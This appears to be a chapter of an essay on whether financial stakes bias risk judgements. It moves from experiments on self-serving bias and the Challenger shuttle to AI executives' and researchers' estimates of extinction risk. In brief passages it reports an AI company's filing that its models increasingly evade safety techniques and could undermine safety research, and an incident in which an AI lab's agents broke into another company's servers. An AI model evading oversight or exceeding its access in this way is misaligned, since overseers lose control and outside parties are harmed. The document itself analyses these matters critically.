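Industrial selection can fill a field with honest sceptics without changing anyone's mind, but having a stake may also change what a person believes. People with a self-serving bias believe what they say, so their honesty does not make their estimates reliable. Suppose that people who profit from a product would sincerely call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so their opinion is almost worthless as evidence, even if we know it is sincere.

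Sincere bias is also harder to deter. The threat of prosecution might restrain executives like those in the tobacco industry who knew their denials were false, but not someone who believes the wrong answer.

### Predicting a judge's award

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, reviews experiments they ran with colleagues to study why people go to court when a settlement would cost them less. They randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, then predicted how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded the plaintiff. Participants earned money or course credit if their predictions were close. The plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice the defendants'.

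Participants had a second reason to predict accurately. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560. Someone who expected too much from the judge was therefore likely to reject good offers and end up worse off.

Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to people giving more weight to evidence that helps their own side. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce it on 98 business students, half of whom had to list the weaknesses in their own case before making a prediction. Among pairs who hadn't listed weaknesses, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, and 35% failed to settle. Among pairs who had, the gap was $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle.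 The $4,676 gap could be due to chance, but with only 23 pairs, the experiment could also have missed a remaining bias of $15,000.

In an earlier experiment, telling participants about the bias had not reduced it. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. An executive who admits that money distorts people's judgement may therefore be no less biased than one who denies it.

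### Agents paid to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can set aside a partisan view when they have a reason to. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. Everyone read the same description of the company. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a valuation that the clients never saw. An agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

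The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. On average, sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $890,000, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $130,000. These effects would explain a gap of about $1 million, but the actual gap was $7.8 million. In a similar experiment, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were.

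How agents were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. Agents on the flat fee favoured their client even though they gained nothing by it. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a salaried employee without shares could be as biased as a shareholder. But each combination of role and payment had only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment.

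Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors had reason to guard against bias, because the consent form mentioned it and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction. Still, the cases were hypothetical, and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process by which professionals become compromised without noticing it "moral seduction".

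### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. They had 147 students play a game of guessing the value of the coins in six jars, which held $18.16 on average. Advisers could examine each jar closely. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed too high. Estimators learned of this conflict in only one version of the game. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results.

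| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Cain suggests that they did so because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and that they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. Estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

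The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to underestimate the jars. Individual guesses were further from the truth. In a second experiment, Cain and his colleagues used four houses, whose prices participants could judge better and which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested an average of $236,137 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when they had to disclose it.

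Most of the exaggeration over the coins was deliberate. Advisers were also paid for accurate private estimates, and these differed between the three versions by no more than chance could explain. The agents who valued the company, by contrast, seem to have believed their biased figures. This may be because valuing a company involves deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence, whereas a jar of coins leaves less room for interpretation. If so, sincere bias should be most common where the evidence is most ambiguous.

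Later research on disclosure is mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that experimental results conflict, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser's lying is unrealistically obvious. Cain was defending his own earlier finding. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

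Because the researchers assigned the roles in these experiments, differences between the groups probably came from the role and not from the kind of person who takes it. But most participants were students or other volunteers playing for a few dollars over an hour or so. A person with millions at stake might take more care to be accurate, or might be far more biased after years of working with colleagues who share the same interest. There is some evidence from working professionals. Babcock and Loewenstein found self-serving views of fairness in pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, and Carnegie Mellon University has described research in which doctors and financial planners judged conflict-of-interest rules in a self-serving way. Researchers still need evidence from outside the laboratory to learn what people believe when they have a great deal to lose.

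### Mortgage managers' own homes

Before American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitisation. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which some employees called these products garbage, and many people concluded that Wall Street had seen the crash coming. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked what people in the business had done with their own money. They picked 400 mid-level securitisation managers, mostly at random, from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and used public records to trace the managers' home purchases and sales. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

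Managers who expected a crash would have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005, near the peak, the securitisation managers made about 12 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. They were also no quicker to sell between 2004 and 2006. Cheng and colleagues measured how well each group timed its purchases and sales by comparing its returns with what it would have earned by keeping the homes it owned in 2000. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts between 2000 and 2010. Managers at firms that sold the securities did 6 points worse than managers at firms that bought them, although the public most suspected the sellers of knowing that a crash was coming.

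The differences between the managers and the lawyers were small enough to be due to chance. The records are therefore good evidence that the managers knew no more than other well-paid professionals, and weaker evidence that they were unusually optimistic. Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against the housing market elsewhere, although this was difficult and costly. The sample also excluded top executives, and a few people who did know might not have noticeably changed the average. The records don't show why most managers missed the danger. Their jobs may have made them optimistic, optimists may have chosen those jobs, or the evidence available at the time may have misled most reasonable people.

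A home purchase is better evidence of belief than an interview because a wrong decision costs the buyer money. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that what people say about AI, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. It suggests that some founders of AI companies who had earlier warned of extinction never really expected it. This is a guess, and the essay offers no evidence comparable to the housing records.

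### Estimates of the space shuttle's risk

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' estimate implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

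Feynman also collected estimates of the risk from the main engines alone. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. NASA's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center said 1 in 300, and its management said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Being further from the hardware may have made the managers overconfident, but it can't explain why the manufacturer's engineers gave a much lower estimate than Marshall's.

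The shuttle program flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68. That record is about 260,000 times as likely if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 as if it was 1 in 100,000. But the engineers may have been too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the early risk. According to a press report quoted on the space-history forum collectSPACE, NASA put the risk at about 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight. On those figures, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss was about 7%.

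NASA had a launch schedule to keep and a programme to defend, even though as a public agency it had no profits to protect. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the shuttle was unpopular and often at risk of cancellation, and that NASA exaggerated how often it would fly and how much money it would save.

Feynman did not settle whether the managers believed their own figure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan first suspected misconduct, but concluded that the managers had sincerely thought they were following the rules. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more normal, until managers accepted it as a routine risk. Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

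Jones also describes decisions that are harder to call sincere. Before the shuttle was due to launch a space probe carrying plutonium, a study found that similar booster rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA told the analysts to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, and a later study for the Air Force found no quantitative justification for the change. During the earlier Apollo programme, an analysis had put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the risk assessments. Later managers could sincerely believe that the shuttle was safe partly because NASA had given up the calculations that might have given them reason to doubt it.

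### Ronald Fisher's doubts about smoking

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, which would explain the link between the two even if smoking were harmless. Defenders of cigarettes used his work before the US Congress in the 1960s. Fisher smoked and was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. He died of colon cancer, which, according to *Making Sense of the Death Race*, long-term smokers get 39% more often than non-smokers.

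Fisher kept smoking, which suggests that he believed his argument, but many people who know that cigarettes are dangerous smoke anyway. He may have wanted the argument to be true because he smoked, or felt free to smoke because he thought it was true. The tobacco companies may have influenced his opinion, or they may have hired him because he already held it. Nobody can know what he would have concluded if he had neither smoked nor been paid.

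His argument was easier to test than his motives. If a gene explained the whole association between smoking and lung cancer, quitting should not have lowered a smoker's risk of the disease, but later studies found that it did.

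## Do AI developers and investors give low estimates of the risk?

Some of the people who profit most from AI give low estimates of its risk, as one would expect if a financial stake lowers such estimates, but others do not. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the designer of most chips for training AI, sees no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Dario Amodei, who stands to make a fortune from Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%.

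### Large technology firms and their investors

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called reducing this risk "a global priority". The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, but the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not.

Most of the executives who did not sign played the danger down or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, although his chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had signed. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and said in December 2023 that AI was much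 more likely to help or even save people than to destroy them. Someone who put the chance of destruction at one in four could say the same, so the remark is weak evidence of what his estimate was.

Nadella and Bezos said these things before AI could do much of what it does now, and they may have changed their minds. In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models and invited public comment, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has changed his position a little. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical", but in a July 2025 essay he wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns".

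According to the journalist Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 and hoped to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Metz writes that Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm by moving into AI. This motive does not show whether Zuckerberg believed the warnings, because someone who sincerely thought the danger was imaginary would have had the same reason to ask.

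Investors don't all agree either. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm owns shares in many AI companies, wrote in June 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error", because AI is not alive and did not evolve to fight for survival. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large round of investment in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, though a pause could have hurt his investment.

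Huang's estimate is the lowest and among the most recent. In September 2026, he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%, called such predictions unscientific and said he preferred existing laws to new AI regulation, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). He also said of AI leaders who issue warnings, "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026). A few days later he called predictions of doom "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

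Huang's figure is less extreme than it sounds because it only covers the period to 2030. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030, which is closer to Huang's figure but still higher. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody has a sound basis for estimating this risk also applies to an estimate of zero.

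Few people have gained more from AI than Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, whose company's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told *The New Yorker* in November 2023 that he had never worried about the technology and that it was no different from how a microwave oven works. But at a speaking engagement described in the same article, he said no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop, a precaution that doesn't fit the microwave comparison. He also accepts that AI can do lesser harm. Hong reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026) that by October 2026 Nvidia was stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

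### The heads of AI developers

The people who run specialised AI companies have as much to lose as Huang, but most of them give much higher estimates. In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of 10 to 25% for Amodei and 10 to 30% for Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number in a July 2025 interview but called the risk "non-zero".

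Amodei's and Musk's estimates are similar to those of two prominent researchers who do not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gives 10 to 20%, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, gives 20%. This suggests that running an AI company does not lower people's estimates a great deal. But lists like this mostly contain people known for talking about the danger, and they do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

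Amodei's estimate has not fallen as his stake has grown. He was already giving a range of 10 to 25% in 2023. By September 2026, Axios reported, a share sale could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, about five times its valuation that February. His emphasis did change for a while. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how good a world with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer". Executives can make a technology sound safer in this way without lowering their risk estimates.

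Yann LeCun is the exception among the developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as below 0.01%, at least a thousand times lower than Amodei's. LeCun has since left Meta to start his own AI company. Both companies have an interest in low estimates of the risk, so his change of job cannot show whether his interests affect his opinion.

The difference between Huang and Amodei probably has more to do with how each came to run an AI business than with the size of his stake. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with others who worried about advanced AI, and Amodei and several colleagues later left it to found Anthropic, partly to put more weight on safety. Nadella and Huang were already running large companies when AI became profitable. This is the kind of selection Holman and Bruner described, but here it favoured people with high estimates of the risk.

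Developers who keep building AI may still believe it has a 25% chance of causing disaster, although critics sometimes argue that nobody who believed this would continue. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows how this could happen in a model of two firms that care only about profit and choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Under some conditions, the only stable outcome is that both firms race at full speed forever. A firm that paused alone would lose ground and still face the risk created by its rival.

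Securitisation managers who expected a crash could have protected themselves by selling their homes. An AI company cannot escape a global catastrophe by closing, so Amodei's decision to keep building AI is much weaker evidence of his beliefs than the managers' home purchases were of theirs.

### Sam Altman's statements since 2015

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The June remark sounds like a joke, unlike the blog post.

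Sam Altman signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, but his tone soon changed. He said in an interview that November, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him, that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to jobs. Fox News later asked him what would happen if AI became smarter than people or decided to take over. He replied that the internet was already smarter than any individual, and that society knew how to live with powerful tools as long as no person or company had far more power than everyone else.

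In September 2026 Altman became more cautious again. Amodei had written that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly, and had promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Altman agreed and, as a first step, committed OpenAI to giving evaluators the same access, as *Who Can Say No?* recounts.

The softer statements of 2023 and 2024 came as OpenAI was growing quickly and had more to fear from regulators and nervous investors. But money alone does not explain the timing. Altman signed the statement four months after Microsoft promised OpenAI billions of dollars in January 2023, and he agreed to slow down in 2026, when OpenAI was worth far more. He may have had little to lose by agreeing, since a slowdown that also bound his rivals would not put OpenAI behind. He may also have changed his mind as he saw how the models behaved.

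Some of the statements are compatible, because a person can expect a good outcome and still think that governments should give priority to preventing a bad one. Altman's 2015 blog post and 2024 essay are harder to reconcile, because the essay mentions the disruption to jobs but leaves out the threat to humanity's existence. But he expressed his views in words rather than probabilities, so nobody can tell how far his estimate of the risk moved.

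### Employees' estimates

In a post on X on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views. The next day Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what people intend, publicly backed him. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

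Other researchers have estimated the risk. Neel Nanda of DeepMind called his own figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, gave his estimate in a *Time* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites, in a note, a press report of an estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

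| Researcher | Employer | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within a decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction, with no date |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Everyone dies because of AI smarter than humans, with no date |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

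Williams's figure is the probability of extinction if no one acts to slow AI. If he thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the risk, his overall estimate would be 35%.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board on the day of Hubinger's post. He warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He gave no number with that warning, though earlier lists put his p(doom) at 46%.

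These people have or had a financial stake in AI, and their estimates are high. But they are a poor sample of the industry's staff, thousands of whom gave no figure. Most of them work on safety, which attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. They also chose to speak during an uproar about extinction, when a colleague who thought the risk was negligible had less reason to post.

Coxon also made an accusation that resembles the one against tobacco companies. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, even the industry's alarming public statements understate what its leaders believe. But this is one former employee's account, without memos like those used to make the case against the cigarette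 companies. At Anthropic, at least, the published estimates do not show such a gap, since Hubinger's is consistent with Amodei's.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must publish a prospectus describing the risks, and investors can sue if it is misleading. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, The State of AI argued that the company had been able to discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences, and that this would change once its officers and directors had to sign a legal document.

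Anthropic's prospectus became public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (28%) cover risks. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards. In the full sentence, quoted in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026), Anthropic neither says whether it shares these concerns nor gives a probability, although Amodei and Hubinger had each given one in public.

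Anthropic also told investors that its safeguards were incomplete and might fail, which makes the condition about safeguards less reassuring. It said its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques and were doing a growing share of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. It also warned that a catastrophe caused by AI might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

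Other companies have been briefer about risk. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, spent 38 of its filing's more than 250 pages on risks, or about 15% at most. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". If Mills is right, SpaceX gave investors a milder account of the danger than Musk has given the public. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers were also working on a listing. In June, Axios expected OpenAI's prospectus to be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026).

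The length of the risk section in a company's filing is a poor measure of how dangerous the company thinks its product is. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum's has 50,400, and it makes quantum computers, which few people expect to cause human extinction.

Meta went public in 2012, and Microsoft and Nvidia did so in the last century, so their prospectuses don't cover modern AI. All three must still describe risks in their annual reports. The risks Microsoft described in its 2024 report are those of an ordinary product, and far less severe than extinction. It warned that flawed algorithms, biased data and offensive or inaccurate output could harm its reputation.

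Lawyers have a strong reason to include a risk even if the executives do not believe in it. If the shares later collapse, investors will find it much harder to sue over a danger that the company described than over one it left out. Including the risk does the company almost no harm, because investors expect a long list of unlikely disasters and rarely sell because of one. The warning is therefore a much weaker statement against interest than it first appears.

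Hubinger's post made the warning even harder to leave out. After the head of a research team had said publicly that AI could kill everyone, omitting the idea from the prospectus would have exposed the company to a lawsuit. Suppose lawyers in this position would include the warning 95% of the time if the executives took extinction seriously, and 80% of the time if they thought it absurd. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so reading the warning should hardly change an investor's view of what the executives believe. The details about evading safety techniques and undermining research are better evidence, because they concern things Anthropic has observed or is already doing, and outsiders know less about them.

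### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach people who would never post about p(doom), so they give a fairer comparison than a list of famous names. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016, according to the group's *FAQ*. The 2023 edition surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and she and her colleagues compared the answers of those in industry with those in academia.

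*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, for both groups. Respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, dividing 100% among five outcomes.

| Median probability | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
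| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits, but no less worried about the dangers. How much people had thought about extinction made more difference than where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little.

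The survey could easily have missed a modest effect of employment. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so if one group typically believed 4% and the other 6%, both might have answered 5%. "Industry" also covers people with very different financial stakes. A researcher at a leading AI company may own shares worth millions, while one who builds software for a bank might lose nothing if governments restricted advanced AI. Some of the academics probably had industry funding.

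Only about 15% of invited researchers took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. A comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* calls a very large distortion implausible, because the invitation presented the survey as about progress in AI, not its dangers. The sponsor has also drawn criticism, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey in connection with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Such a bias might raise risk estimates from both industry and academia, but it would not obviously hide a difference between them.

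Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are therefore higher than the typical researcher's but not unusual. LeCun's and Huang's are far lower than the typical researcher's.

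More recent surveys have covered policy and smaller disasters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert put the chance at 62%, and the median superforecaster at 70%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower estimates of the risk of extinction than experts did, so their doubts seem to be about extinction rather than serious harm in general.

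In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, above 10% if companies and governments carried on as usual. An executive who dismissed the risk of extinction could still have a lot to lose if the public expected disasters of this size.

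Other influences may matter as much as money. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because studying the risks makes people more worried, or because worried people are more likely to study them. Academics may also avoid dramatic forecasts because of the field's early failures, an explanation Baum gave in 2018 and an academic AI researcher repeats in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). If this caution lowers academics' estimates and a financial stake lowers industry estimates, the two groups could agree on a figure, such as 5%, that is too low.

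## Have AI companies used the methods of the tobacco and lead industries?

A company can mislead the public even if its leaders openly give high estimates of the risk. The tobacco and lead industries paid for research, asked for more proof, withheld findings, pressured critics and fought regulation. AI companies have done things that resemble each of these. Most of their actions also have innocent explanations, and few internal documents showing what the companies intended have become public.

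### Paying for research

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert Philip Morris programme to recruit scientists who might oppose limits on second-hand smoke. The Abdallas looked up 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They recorded whether each had ever received research money from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They also counted looser ties, such as a student fellowship or a past job.

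| Professors | Number | Direct funding, where known | Any tie, where known | Any tie, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 52% | 84% | 47% |
| Working on AI | 135 | 58% | 88% | 56% |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 58% | 97% | 65% |

The higher figures leave out the professors, about 45% of the total, whose websites gave too little information. The overall share would be 47% if none of those professors had a tie and 91% if all of them did. People who cite the study often omit this qualification. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025), for example, gives the 88% and 97% as if they covered every professor.

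Many of the ties may also be slight, since a single internship decades ago would count. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general, so the figures are not evidence that companies singled out their likely critics for grants.

Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, had an organiser with recent ties to a large technology company. The exception featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Of 17 opinion pieces on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had an author with recent ties to a large technology company.

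Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse the companies of trying to corrupt research, because nobody has seen the documents that would prove it. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes, after colleagues insisted that peer review was enough protection. Their study shows how common professors' ties to the companies were before ChatGPT, but it did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions than those without. Google has argued that funding matters, questioning a watchdog group's critical research on the grounds that Oracle, a competitor, had paid for it.

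Companies can influence research without paying for it if they control the data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which Meta let academics study its platforms' effects on the 2020 US election, but required its approval for every experiment. The project's outside observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which made the platforms less harmful during the study.

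Outside investigators who depend on an AI company's permission cannot be sure they have seen everything important. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics said METR had too little time and access. That was still more access than the tobacco companies gave, since they never let outsiders into their laboratories.

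### Demanding evidence before regulation

Under the Kehoe rule, leaded gasoline counted as safe until someone proved otherwise. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, see a similar danger in calls to hold AI regulation to a high standard of evidence. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and said that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should not write new rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

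Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study the harms that are easiest to measure. A technology can also work well for years before it fails disastrously. Waiting for proof therefore favours the companies that hold much of the evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with its AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how the developer works, for example by requiring it to register large models, assess their risks and report accidents. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules and found that in February 2025 the United States had fully adopted only one, a government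 institute for AI safety, while the European Union had adopted nine.

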